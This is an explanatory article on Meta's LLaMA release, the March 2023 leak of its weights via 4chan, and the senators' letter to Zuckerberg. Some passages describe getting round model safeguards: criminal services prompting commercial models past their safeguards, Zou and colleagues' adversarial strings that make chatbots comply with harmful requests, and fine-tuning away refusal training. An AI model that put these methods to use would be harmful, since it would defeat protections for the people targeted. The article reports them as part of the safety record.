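# The LLaMA weights leak of March 2023 and the Senate letter to Zuckerberg

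## Meta's research-only release and the leak, February to March 2023

LLaMA (Large Language Model Meta AI) is a family of four language models that Meta announced on 24 February 2023. Meta let only approved researchers download the models. Within a week, an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a link that let anyone download the files, and copies spread quickly. In June 2023, two United States senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had assessed the risk. People now often cite the episode when they argue over whether AI developers should let others download their models.

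### Weights and ways of releasing them

A language model computes what is likely to come next in a stretch of text, using numbers learned in training called weights, or parameters. Anyone with the weights, the code and enough hardware can run the model and alter it without the developer's knowledge.

A base model is trained on a large mass of text and continues whatever text it receives. It has had no further training to follow instructions or refuse requests. Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who publishes on GitHub as shawwn (2023), compared LLaMA to the autocomplete in an email program and said that a user who wants an account of relativity should type the opening words of one, because a direct question may not get an answer. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can turn a base model into a chatbot or change its behaviour in other ways. It needs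 far less computing power than the original training.

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI did not release the weights of their newest models in early 2023. They offered only consumer products or an API, according to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. People who use an API send text to the developer's servers and receive text back, so the developer can log requests, block some of them, close an account or withdraw the model. Open weights are weights that anyone may download, whether or not the licence, code and training data meet the definition of open source. A developer who publishes them gives up all these controls.

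Meta chose a gated release, in which only applicants the developer approves may download the weights. This limits who gets the first copies, but each recipient holds a complete working model and can share it with anyone. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer approves 1,000 applicants and that each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the files. The chance that at least one leaks them is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

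### The models

*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) describes models with 6.7, 13.0, 32.5 and 65.2 billion parameters, which Meta rounds to 7B, 13B, 33B and 65B. The team trained the two smaller models on 1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and the two larger on 1.4 trillion. OpenAI had trained GPT-3, its 175-billion-parameter model described in 2020, on only about 300 billion (SiliconANGLE, *Meta releases LLaMA to democratize access to large language AI models*, 2023). Two thirds of LLaMA's training text came from CommonCrawl, a public archive of web pages. The rest was a second filtered web collection, computer code, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and questions and answers from Stack Exchange. The architecture was a standard transformer with modifications that other groups had already published.

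Meta trained its small LLaMA models for unusually long. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind had worked out how to divide a fixed training budget between model size and the amount of text, and they recommended about 200 billion tokens for a 10-billion-parameter model. Touvron and colleagues object that this rule counts only the cost of training. Running a model also costs money, and that cost grows with the number of weights because each new token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight. A 13-billion-parameter model therefore does about a thirteenth of GPT-3's arithmetic per token. Training a small model to a given level of performance may take more computing power than training a large one, but the small model is cheaper to run afterwards. The 7B model was still improving after a trillion tokens.

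The same choice made LLaMA easy to spread, which Touvron and colleagues do not discuss. Presser gives the total size of the four models as about 235 billion bytes in the notes to a download script he published after the leak. That is two bytes per weight, or roughly 13 gigabytes for the smallest model and 130 for the largest. GPT-3 would take 350 gigabytes at the same precision. LLaMA-13B could run on a single V100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), while models of GPT-3's size needed several. Training the 65B model occupied 2,048 of Nvidia's A100 processors for about three weeks, but Presser downloaded all four models to a server in Chicago in 98 minutes.

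The team tested LLaMA against GPT-3 and two models that outsiders could not download, DeepMind's Chinchilla (70 billion parameters) and Google's PaLM (540 billion). The table shows the percentage of correct answers on four of the tests.

| Test | GPT-3 175B | Chinchilla 70B | PaLM 540B | LLaMA 13B | LLaMA 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 60.5 | 83.7 | 88.0 | 78.1 | 85.3 |
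| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 78.9 | 80.8 | 83.4 | 79.2 | 84.2 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 70.2 | 74.9 | 81.1 | 73.0 | 77.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 43.9 | 67.5 | 69.3 | 46.9 | 63.4 |

LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3 on five of the seven common-sense tests for which both had scores, despite having less than a tenth of the parameters. LLaMA-65B was roughly level with the best models of the day on common-sense questions but behind them on MMLU. Touvron and colleagues suggest that it trailed on MMLU because it was trained on only 177 gigabytes of books and academic papers, compared with up to two terabytes for its rivals. They also say LLaMA-65B beat Chinchilla on every common-sense test except BoolQ, but it is ahead there too in their own figures. The comparisons are somewhat loose because the team took the other models' scores from those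 models' papers.

In the paper, Touvron and colleagues report that fine-tuning the 65B model on examples of instructions raised its MMLU score from 63.4 to 68.9, past Chinchilla's. They stress how little fine-tuning this took. The result bears on what happened next because anyone else with the weights could try the same thing.

### Meta's terms and its reasons

Meta released the code and the weights under separate licences. It published the inference code, which loads the weights and generates text, on GitHub under GPLv3. That licence lets anyone use, change and share the software, provided that any altered versions they distribute carry the same terms. The weights came under a non-commercial licence. Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement* bars recipients from using, copying, modifying or distributing the material for commercial or production purposes, military purposes, surveillance or biometric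 processing, and from helping anyone else do so.

Researchers applied for the weights through a Google form. According to the instructions in Meta's *LLaMA* repository, an approved applicant received an email with a signed web address, pasted it into a script called download.sh and ran the script. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta promised to judge applications case by case and invited them from academic researchers, people affiliated with government, civil society and academic organisations, and industry research laboratories.

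In its announcement, Meta argued that few researchers could afford to train or run large models, and that this had slowed work on known faults such as bias, toxicity and the potential to generate misinformation. It said smaller models would let more people study those faults and test remedies. Meta made the licence non-commercial "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse". Touvron and colleagues added that releasing the models could save energy, because other groups would not need to repeat the training.

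Meta described the release as more open than it was. Its announcement said the company was "publicly releasing" LLaMA, and SiliconANGLE quoted Zuckerberg the same day as saying Meta was "committed to this open model of research". Meta did release the code openly, but researchers had to apply for the weights and wait.

### What Meta published about the risks

The paper reports four tests for bias, toxicity and misinformation. In the first, the team gave the models about 100,000 sentence openings to complete, and an automatic service rated the toxicity of the completions from 0 to 1. The 7B model averaged 0.106 and the 65B model 0.128. When the prompts began by asking for a polite and respectful completion, the 7B model's score fell to 0.081, but the 65B model's rose to 0.141.

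A second test measured how often a model rates a stereotyped sentence as more likely than its opposite. LLaMA-65B did so in 66.6% of cases, slightly less often than GPT-3 (67.2%) and OPT, an earlier Meta model (69.5%). On religion its rate was 79%, markedly higher than either. In the third test, on pronouns and occupations, LLaMA-65B made more mistakes when a person's gender was not the usual one for the job, which the team takes as evidence that the model had absorbed social bias. The last test used questions designed to draw out common falsehoods. LLaMA-65B answered truthfully 57% of the time, compared with 28% for GPT-3, but Touvron and colleagues still consider LLaMA's rate low and expect the model to make things up. They concede that the tests are "not sufficient to fully understand the risks".

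A model card is a short document that describes what a model is for and where it fails. Meta's *LLaMA Model Card* names researchers as the intended users and explains that LLaMA is a base model that was not trained on human feedback, so it can produce toxic or offensive content and false information. Meta warns against building applications on it without further work on the risks, and against using it for decisions about "matters central to human life". The only mitigation listed is a filter on the training data, which favoured web pages resembling Wikipedia and the pages Wikipedia cites.

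All of this concerns what the models might produce for a well-meaning user. Neither the body of the paper nor the model card discusses what would happen if a recipient shared the weights, and neither reports a test of deliberate misuse, such as writing spam or running a fraud. The card lists misinformation among the risky uses, but as something for developers to investigate before they build a product. The omission is hard to reconcile with the announcement, where Meta gave misuse as its reason for restricting the licence. The two senators later criticised the card as not detailed enough.

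### The leak

Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* gives the most detailed account of the first hours. A user named "llamanon" posted a torrent in a long-running thread about chatbots on 4chan's technology board. A torrent lets people download files in pieces from one another's computers, so a company has no central server to shut down. The magazine mentions the 7B and 65B models, but the torrent very probably held all four models. Presser downloaded the full set from Meta's servers and pointed his torrent program at those files. It began sharing them at once, which happens only when the files are identical to those in the torrent.

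Someone then posted the torrent link on Meta's own GitHub repository in a pull request, a proposal to change a project's files that anyone can open and the owner can accept or refuse. It was titled "Save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently" and proposed adding the link next to Meta's application form. Analytics India Magazine read it as a dig at the application process. A second pull request offered a torrent of an alternative set of weights. Both proposals came from outsiders, and their presence on Meta's page does not mean that Meta endorsed the torrent.

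Press reports disagree about the day of the leak. Analytics India Magazine puts the 4chan post at about 9:45 p.m. Indian time on a Thursday, which is 16:15 UTC on 2 March. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* dates it to the Friday, and Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* gives 3 March. Time zones do not explain the difference well, because at 16:15 UTC it was still Thursday everywhere in Europe and the Americas, and Friday had begun only in East Asia and further east. The pull request is better evidence than any of the articles, because GitHub automatically timestamped it at 23:05 UTC on 2 March. The torrent must have existed by then, so 2 March is the right date, though the exact hour of the post rests on one magazine's report. The outlets that gave 3 March may have been counting from when the link spread beyond 4chan, but that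 is a guess.

Presser told The Verge on 6 March that he had started the torrent, seen that it would need more than 16 hours, and begun looking through the files that had already arrived. Among them was a copy of the download script, which still contained a working personal link that Meta had sent to an approved applicant. The link delivered the weights from Meta's servers at 220 megabytes a second. Presser announced this on Twitter and put a script on GitHub so that others could use the link. His notes place this at around 4 March, about two days after the 4chan post, so the link had apparently kept working for two days inside a torrent that anyone could open. Meta shut it off within about two hours of his announcement. Presser had a copy of the files on another host before morning, and later in the month Meta began sending takedown notices.

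### Who leaked the files

It is documented that someone calling themselves llamanon posted the torrent, and that it contained a download link Meta had issued to one particular recipient. The rest is inference. Presser doubted that the leaker worked for Meta, since the company was sending such links to outside researchers, and he thought Meta could identify the recipient by checking the link against its own list. Analytics India Magazine went further and described the identifier in the link as a device for catching leakers. It may have been, but personal links are also an ordinary way to control downloads.

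Presser is right that Meta could use a match to identify whose link it was. But a match would not show that this person wrote the 4chan post, because the recipient could have shared the link or the files with a colleague, or lost control of an email account. Neither Presser nor the two outlets that covered the leak in most detail, Analytics India Magazine and CyberScoop, named llamanon, and nobody seems to have publicly identified them since.

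Meta did not deny the leak when Vice asked about it. A spokesperson told CyberScoop that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and that the company still believed its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness. Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (2023) reported that Meta would continue its open research. Chris Meserole, who directed an AI initiative at the Brookings Institution, thought Meta had ended up with the worst of both open and restricted release. He told CyberScoop that most of the public still had no ready access to LLaMA, but it was now "accessible to every malicious actor that seeks it out".

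## What people did with the leaked model, and Meta's attempts to remove copies

### Meta's takedown requests

Meta defended its gated release while it tried to get the copies taken down. It told Motherboard, the technology section of Vice, that the release was "consistent with how we have shared previous large language models". In the week after the leak, Clément Delangue, chief executive of the model-hosting site Hugging Face, posted a staff notice about Meta's request to remove a user's LLaMA repository and warned users not to upload the weights. Vice places the repository on GitHub, but Hugging Face is much more likely, since Delangue had no reason to post staff notices for another company. Copies had appeared on both sites, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

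Meta (2023), through its agent OpSec Online, sent GitHub a takedown notice dated 20 March against llama-dl, the repository that held Presser's download script. OpSec asked GitHub to cut off access and to act against the account holder. It also asserted, after looking at a sample, that all or most of the repository's forks (copies made by other users in their own accounts) infringed to the same extent. Because there were more than 100 forks, GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories.

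Presser's repository contained a short script and some notes. The weights were on Cloudflare, where he had uploaded them in about 90 minutes after Meta shut off the original link. He chose Cloudflare because its storage service charges nothing for outgoing data. At nine cents a gigabyte, a common price elsewhere, a thousand downloads of all four models would have cost him about $21,000. US law lets a copyright owner complain about links to infringing material as well as the material itself. But according to GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice*, web addresses and facts, including data, are generally not copyrightable. Meta's complaint therefore depended on whether it had a copyright in the weights.

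If a user disputes such a notice, GitHub waits 10 to 14 days and then restores the material unless the claimant has gone to court, according to its *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*. Presser posted a draft counter-notice dated 31 March 2023. The name and address are blank, and a chatbot probably wrote the text, since it follows an instruction to draft one. The draft does not show that he filed anything. In early 2024, however, Plagiarism Today's *3 Count* summarised a Business Insider report that the affected user had filed a counter-notice, that GitHub had restored the content, and that Meta had apparently taken no further legal action.

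Henderson and Lemley (2024) likewise write in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that Meta gave up as the model spread and people began to contest its requests. They cite only the original notice for this, so the Business Insider report is better evidence.

Even an uncontested takedown would have closed only one route to the files and left every existing copy in place. A torrent link contains a fingerprint computed from the files' contents, rather than a server address like an ordinary link. The torrent program uses the fingerprint to find other people who have the same files, and the download works as long as the people connected have one complete set between them.

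Copies also stayed on ordinary websites. An independent server has kept a mirror of shawwn's *llama-dl*. *LLaMA model* (2023), a guide for users of a popular program for running chatbots at home, recommended unofficial Hugging Face uploads of all four models in July 2023, four months after Meta's requests. It gave a torrent as the alternative.

### Whether anyone can own model weights

Henderson and Lemley think US copyright probably doesn't cover model weights. The law requires a human author, and although developers choose the training text and method, an algorithm sets the billions of numbers. The US Copyright Office has compared a person who prompts an image generator to someone instructing a commissioned artist, and Henderson and Lemley think the comparison fits a developer at least as well. They also point out that the copyright statute excludes procedures and methods of operation.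 Weights arguably fit that description, since they determine how a program turns an input into an output.

A good objection to this is that courts do protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes, although hardly anyone can read it. Someone who downloads LLaMA also copies the whole file, whereas many defendants who won software cases had copied only a functional part of a program. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of source code that programmers wrote by hand, and that weights are not a translation of any such text. A developer might still claim to have selected the training data creatively, but Henderson and Lemley doubt that this would work when most of the selection is automatic, as it was for LLaMA, which took two thirds of its text from CommonCrawl.

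*Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) instead treats the weights as a copy or derivative work of the training data. On this view, the people who wrote the training text have a copyright claim on the model. The developer's investment could be protected separately by the *sui generis* right that European law gives to makers of databases. The United States has no such right, so Meta could not have relied on it in a takedown notice under American law.

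Meta could hardly have adopted that theory anyway, because authors were suing it for training LLaMA on their books and arguing that the model was itself an infringing derivative of those books. A judge rejected that part of their case, as Litigation Daily noted in an interview with Meta's lawyers. Lemley helped defend Meta, which gave him a professional interest in the view that a model is not a copy of its training data. But his conclusion that Meta may not own its weights does not help the company. Presser was also connected to the lawsuit, because he had compiled Books3, a large collection of copyrighted books that Meta used to train LLaMA.

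The research licence was also not much use against people who got LLaMA from the torrent, because a contract binds only those who agree to it, and they had not. Meta might have had a claim against the approved applicant whose link leaked. But Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce restrictions on how people use its models, and no court had ruled on whether weights can be copyrighted.

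### Running LLaMA on ordinary computers

At first, hardware limited the effect of the leak more than the law did. Stella Biderman, who directed the research group EleutherAI, pointed out in The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* that most people did not own the equipment to run the largest model. Quantization soon lowered that barrier by storing each weight in fewer bits, which reduces the memory a model needs. At the 16 bits per weight Meta used, the 65B model takes up about 130 gigabytes (65.2 billion weights × 16 bits / 8 bits per byte).

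| Model | Weights (billions) | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 6.7 | 13 GB | 6.7 GB | 3.4 GB |
| 13B | 13.0 | 26 GB | 13 GB | 6.5 GB |
| 33B | 32.5 | 65 GB | 33 GB | 16 GB |
| 65B | 65.2 | 130 GB | 65 GB | 33 GB |

Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the program divides the weights into small blocks, often of 32, and stores one scaling factor for each block and a small whole number for each weight. Suppose a block includes the weights 0.70, −0.32, 0.11 and 0.04, and the scaling factor is 0.1. The program stores 7, −3, 1 and 0. When it runs the model, it multiplies these by 0.1 and gets 0.7, −0.3, 0.1 and 0. Rounding makes the model less accurate, but usually by far less than the saving in memory might suggest. Real 4-bit files are a little larger than those in the table because the scaling factors also take up space.

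Within days of the leak, people were running LLaMA on rented or consumer hardware. On 5 March, Shawn Presser (shawwn) added to his notes a comment from a user who was running the 65B model at 8 bits on one A100 processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, rented for $1.50 an hour. The model would not have fitted at 16 bits, and Presser told The Verge that running it usually took eight such processors. Analytics India Magazine reported that others were running LLaMA on a single RTX 3060, a graphics card sold to gamers. One person ran the 7B model on a desktop computer's CPU at several words a second.

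On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, which made LLaMA much easier to run on personal computers. He had rewritten the code for running the model in C and C++, so it needed no GPU or other software libraries. At 4 bits per weight, the 7B model fitted in an ordinary laptop's memory. It also ran faster, because the processor has to read every weight from memory for each new token. If the memory delivers 50 gigabytes a second, the original 13.4-gigabyte model can produce at most about 4 tokens a second, and the 3.4-gigabyte 4-bit version about 15. Someone soon ran the 7B model on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer the size of a bank card, though each token took about ten seconds.

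Biderman was still right about the 65B model, which even at 4 bits needed more memory than most home computers had. But the 13B model had matched or beaten GPT-3 on most of Meta's common-sense tests, and at 4 bits it needed only about 6.5 gigabytes. Gerganov's program came without weights, so users supplied their own, and it worked equally well with files from Meta or from the torrent. The program has stayed in use long after LLaMA and now runs models from many other developers. By May 2026 more than 109,000 GitHub users had starred it, which is roughly like bookmarking it.

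Many of the first people to try LLaMA thought it was poor. In the interview text he posted as shawwn, Presser blamed the default settings that Meta's code used to choose each next word, which included no penalty for repetition, so the model kept going on about the same thing. After changing them, he found LLaMA very close to GPT-3. This was an impression, based mainly on its knowledge of Star Trek.

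### Alpaca and Vicuna

Presser predicted on 6 March that a clever research group would turn LLaMA into something like ChatGPT within a year or so. A week later, on 13 March, Rohan Taori and colleagues at Stanford University announced a first attempt called Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of the 7B model. They started with 175 instructions and answers that people had written for an earlier project, then used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to generate 52,000 more in the same style for less than $500. Fine-tuning LLaMA on these took three hours on eight A100s and cost less than $100.

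Five of Alpaca's authors compared its answers with those of text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had written which. They preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times. The test was small, and the authors were judging their own work. In May 2023, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley examined models trained this way and found that human raters liked them at first, because they had picked up ChatGPT's fluent and confident style. On tasks that the training examples did not cover, however, the models had hardly closed the gap between the base model and ChatGPT.

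Stanford also put a public demo of Alpaca online but took it down about a week later, citing hosting costs and inadequate content filters. Taori and colleagues had already warned that Alpaca made things up, and gave an example in which it named the wrong capital for Tanzania.

Taori and colleagues were the kind of academic researchers Meta had invited to apply for access, and nothing suggests that they used the torrent. They published their examples and code but withheld the fine-tuned weights while they asked Meta for guidance. Withholding the weights gave Meta little practical protection, because anyone with a leaked copy of the 7B model could now fine-tune it the same way. Within days the programmer Eric Wang published Alpaca-LoRA, which did the fine-tuning in a few hours on one consumer graphics card. His code downloaded LLaMA from a Hugging Face upload that Meta had not authorised.

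Wang's method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights unchanged and trains two much smaller matrices for each large matrix it adjusts. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix contains about 16.8 million weights. Two 4,096 by 8 matrices contain 65,536 in total, or 0.4% as many. Training so few weights requires much less expensive hardware.

Researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the University of California, San Diego released Vicuna on 30 March. They fine-tuned the 13B model on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared on a website. Training cost about $300. They then had GPT-4 grade the answers to 80 questions, and Vicuna's total was 92% of ChatGPT's. The team called this evaluation non-scientific. Some of the same researchers later showed that GPT-4 tends to give longer answers higher grades, and that the order in which it sees the answers affects its grading.

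To respect Meta's licence, the Vicuna team released only the differences between its weights and LLaMA's. Users had to add these to the original weights to get a working chatbot, and a leaked copy worked just as well as an official one. It seems that both Alpaca and Vicuna could have been made without the leak, but it let more people run them, copy the method and make their own versions.

### Predictions of harm and benefit

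Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher, told people after the leak to expect a lot of personalised spam and phishing, and called opening up such models a terrible idea. CyberScoop also said the leak made misuse more likely. Presser expected the benefits to outweigh the harms by at least ten to one. He argued that using a language model for crime takes talent, dedication and time, which criminals tend to lack. He did see a danger that someone could connect a model to a telephone and have it try to defraud elderly people all day, every day.

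The best evidence of criminal use comes from a 2024 study by Zilong Lin and colleagues at Indiana University, which examined 212 malicious services and projects built on language models, which they call "Malla". They identified eight underlying models. Most were commercial models that the operators reached through an API, often with prompts designed to get round the safeguards. One of the others was Pygmalion-13B, which volunteers had made by fine-tuning LLaMA-13B for role-play. Another was an uncensored version of Llama 2, a model Meta had released openly in July 2023. LLaMA's descendants were therefore a small part of what the operators used. The seller of WormGPT, perhaps the best-known of these services, advertised it as running on GPT-J, an open model from 2021.

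In June 2023, the Washington Post reported on another use, a chatbot called Allie that an anonymous creator had built with LLaMA for sexual role-play, including fantasies of rape and abuse. Meta had not yet released a later Llama model, so Allie must have run on the February model or a derivative of it. Readers will disagree about whether this was harmful or a private matter, but it was well outside a research licence.

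Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them at an institute under the People's Liberation Army, had fine-tuned a Llama model on military dialogue to make a tool called ChatBIT. Reuters described the base as an earlier 13B model from Meta, which could mean either the leaked LLaMA or Llama 2, since both came in that size. The case shows military interest in Meta's weights, but it is weak evidence about the leak, because by then anyone could find Llama 2 online.

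None of this measures how much spam or phishing people wrote with LLaMA, so Ladish's forecast remains largely untested. The record probably understates misuse of downloaded models, because Meta cannot see what people do with a copy on a home computer, whereas OpenAI has been able to report influence campaigns that used its systems. The text itself may not reveal misuse either, since a phishing email can look exactly like an honest one, as Henderson and Lemley point out. Still, if LLaMA had been far more useful to criminals than the alternatives, Lin and colleagues would probably have found it behind more of the services they examined.

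Some of the benefits are easier to trace. In July 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used the weights of Vicuna, a derivative of LLaMA, to search for strings of characters that make a chatbot comply with harmful requests. They needed the weights because their method calculates how a change to each character would affect the model's answer. Many of the strings also worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard, whose weights they did not have. The work was useful to people trying to make chatbots safer, but it also gave attackers a method. Approved researchers could have assembled Vicuna without the torrent, so the gated release deserves at least as much credit as the leak.

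Meta's own examples of Llama's benefits come from its later models. In a submission to the US Copyright Office, Meta (2024) cited Meditron, a medical model that researchers at Yale and the Swiss university EPFL first built on Llama 2, and OpenBioLLM, a biomedical model based on Llama 3. It also said that the Pratham Education Foundation, an Indian charity, used Llama to help young mothers answer questions about early childhood care. Meta had offered Llama 2 and Llama 3 for general download, so the two medical projects did not depend on the files that llamanon posted.

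## The senators' letter and Meta's response, June and July 2023

On 6 June 2023, three months after the leak, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley sent Mark Zuckerberg a letter with nine questions about LLaMA and asked for answers by 15 June. Meta had no legal duty to reply because the letter was not a subpoena. Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was its ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. Three weeks before the letter, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had testified before the same subcommittee and agreed with calls for a new agency to regulate AI.

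### The senators' argument

The Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal (2023) published the letter in full. The senators argue that Meta should have expected LLaMA to spread. The company gave complete copies to researchers, and "regrettably, but predictably" the model was on BitTorrent within days. The senators call the protections around the release "seemingly minimal" and say Meta had apparently done little to stop the model from helping with dangerous or criminal tasks. Meta also could not undo the release, because criminals can go on using released weights indefinitely, whereas a company that keeps a model on its own servers can change it when people abuse it.

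The senators' main charge was that Meta had apparently not thought about a leak in advance, as it needed to if a leak was both likely and irreversible. They found no sign of a "meaningful risk assessment" in the paper or the model card, and compared both unfavourably with what OpenAI had published about ChatGPT and GPT-4. In a press release from Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), they added that Meta's vetting of applicants seemed minimal.

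The senators conceded several points in favour of open release. They accepted that researchers with a full model can do work that is harder with a closed system, and they found the argument that outsiders can discover and fix vulnerabilities compelling. They also warned that concentrating AI in a few companies could stifle competition and entrench the incumbents. They qualified their claim that companies can control centralised models better with the phrase "at least at this stage". They proposed no ban or licensing rule, but they mentioned that Congress was considering legislation and that Meta was already under a consent decree with the Federal Trade Commission.

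The nine questions fall into five subjects.

| Subject | Questions | What the senators asked |
|---|---|---|
| The decision to release | 1 | Whether Meta had assessed the risk of the weights reaching unauthorised people, how many researchers it approved and by what criteria, what safeguards it used or considered, and whom it consulted |
| The aftermath | 2, 4 | What Meta had done to limit the damage and track misuse, including any takedown notices, and what it had changed or learned |
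| The model's behaviour | 3 | What Meta did during and after training to prevent uses such as fraud, self-harm and cybercrime |
| Future releases | 5, 6, 7 | Whether Meta had considered API access or a restricted environment on its own servers, when it would withhold a model, and whether it would publish a document like GPT-4's system card, OpenAI's account of that model's risks and tests |
| Users' data | 8, 9 | Whether Meta had trained LLaMA on anything from Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp users, and when it used personal data for AI research |

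Question 1 mattered most because outsiders could read the model card or try the model, but only Meta knew what its staff had discussed before February. The questions about users' data had little to do with the leak.

### The senators' evidence

The letter's most concrete example is a request for a note in which the writer pretends to be someone's son and asks for money. The senators wrote that ChatGPT would refuse the request and LLaMA would write the note, but they cited no source for the test. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse such requests, whereas LLaMA was a base model. The comparison shows that Meta released LLaMA without this safeguard, but not that LLaMA was more dangerous than OpenAI's own base models. Refusal training would have been weak protection after a leak, because anyone with the weights can fine-tune a model to stop refusing.

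The senators called it stunning that Meta "appears not to have even considered the ethical implication of its public release". This is wrong as a general claim, since the model card warns about risky uses and the paper covers more than the "technical measurements of bias" that the senators mention. But neither document appears to consider what would follow if the weights got out, so the criticism is fair on that point.

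This claim covers only what Meta published. Meta could have discussed a leak internally, and there is some evidence that it worried about wide access. *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024) recounts how Meta opened a science chatbot called Galactica to everyone in November 2022 and shut it down after three days of criticism for its false and offensive answers. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later said Meta restricted LLaMA because of the abuse it had received over Galactica. His explanation shows concern about public reaction, but doesn't show that Meta assessed what criminals might do with the weights. The senators wrote only that Meta "appears" to have made no such assessment, and they asked Meta about it.

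The senators' examples of early misuse are weak. They say people had used LLaMA to write Tinder profiles and automate conversations, but cite a Vice article whose headline describes people "trying" to do this. Automated conversations could be used in a romance scam, but the senators do not say that this had happened. Their other example is Stanford's Alpaca chatbot. They say its demo was closed because it gave incorrect and troubling answers, and leave out the cost of running it, which is in the headline of the article they cite. An academic project is also odd evidence of abuse by "bad actors". The senators acknowledge that the full scope of abuse "remains to be seen".

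The senators got one statistic wrong. To show how people had abused Stable Diffusion, an image generator with open weights, they wrote that pornographic deepfakes "disproportionately feature women 96% of the time". The headline of the article in their footnote gives 96% as the share of deepfake videos that are pornographic. The article also dates from 2019, three years before Stable Diffusion came out. The senators' wider point, that people used the generator to make sexual images of real women without consent, does not depend on the number.

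In their letter, the senators also hinted that the leak may have suited Meta. They put the word "leak" in quotation marks and noted that LeCun had called open models key to the company's commercial success. They offered no evidence that Meta wanted the files on 4chan, and the company's takedown requests suggest that it did not.

### Objections to the letter

VentureBeat collected reactions from several people who worked on or studied open models. Christopher Manning, director of the Stanford AI Lab, accepted that people could use LLaMA for spam or disinformation but did not consider the release an unacceptable risk. He argued that the models were smaller and less capable than the best from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and not dramatically bigger than models that volunteers had already published, such as the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. He also thought that regulating the use of a technology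 was often better than regulating access to it.

This is the best of the objections, because it concerns what people now call marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. The senators had claimed that LLaMA differed from earlier public models in "size and sophistication". They were wrong about size, since BLOOM, which an international research project had published in 2022, had 176 billion parameters. But size is also a weak basis for Manning's reassurance, as LLaMA-13B's results against the much larger GPT-3 had shown. And if Manning was right that the risk was acceptable, an assessment should have come out in Meta's favour, but that would not show that Meta had made one.

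Manning and William Falcon, chief executive of the software company Lightning AI, both pointed to a newer model, also called Falcon, that they considered better than LLaMA. The Technology Innovation Institute, which the government of the United Arab Emirates backs, had made the 40-billion-parameter model available. Manning concluded that LLaMA's release had made little difference to how language models spread. William Falcon wondered whether American officials would tell the UAE that it could not publish its model.

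The UAE model gives good reason to doubt that restricting Meta alone would have kept such models from the public for long. But it does little to defend Meta's decision to share LLaMA in February, because the institute did not release the 40B model until late May.

Vipul Ved Prakash was chief executive of Together, whose business depended on open models and whose RedPajama project had recreated LLaMA's training data. He called the letter a "misguided attempt at limiting access to a new technology" and its concerns straw men. Drawing on his experience building a widely used spam filter, he said spammers had much cheaper ways to write messages than a language model. This argument is persuasive for bulk spam, where one text goes to millions of people, but less so for fraud aimed at individuals, where the criminal needs a different and believable message for each victim. Prakash also compared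 LLaMA to programming languages, which nobody restricts even though people use them to write malicious programs. He did not address whether Meta had considered the risks.

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected to the pressure itself. He called the letter a "nasty gram" with an unstated "or else", and feared that lawmakers would in effect regulate companies that host open models by pressuring them, without passing a law. The letter's references to legislation and the consent decree give this reading some support. But his objection is to how senators use their influence, and someone who fully agreed with it could still want an answer to question 1.

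William Falcon went further, telling VentureBeat that it almost felt as if OpenAI and Congress were working together. The only evidence he gave was that the letter came as a surprise. The senators also warned against entrenching incumbent technology firms, which they would have been unlikely to do on OpenAI's behalf.

### What Zuckerberg said that week

Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter when VentureBeat asked. No written reply to the nine questions appears to be public, though Meta may have answered the senators privately.

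Zuckerberg defended Meta's general position at a staff meeting on 8 June, two days after the letter. He said the company remained committed to an "open science-based approach" to AI research, VentureBeat reported. *After a Rocky Year, Zuckerberg Lays Out Meta’s Road Map to Employees* (The New York Times, 2023) gives a fuller account, citing two people who were there. According to them, Zuckerberg said that open-source software gets more outside scrutiny because millions of technologists can see it, and that he hoped people would be able to build many different AI programs instead of relying on a few from two or three large companies.

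Zuckerberg went into more detail in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman released the same week. When Fridman asked about the leak, Zuckerberg replied that Meta had been clear that nobody had a licence to put LLaMA into products, and that reputable companies had respected this. He acknowledged that the model "did leave the building" because Meta had shared it with so many researchers. Asked what he had learned, he talked mostly about fine-tuning. He said outside groups had tried many ways of making the model safer, and Meta could borrow the best of them. He also praised people who had got LLaMA to run on laptops, and said Meta had saved money by using their more efficient code.

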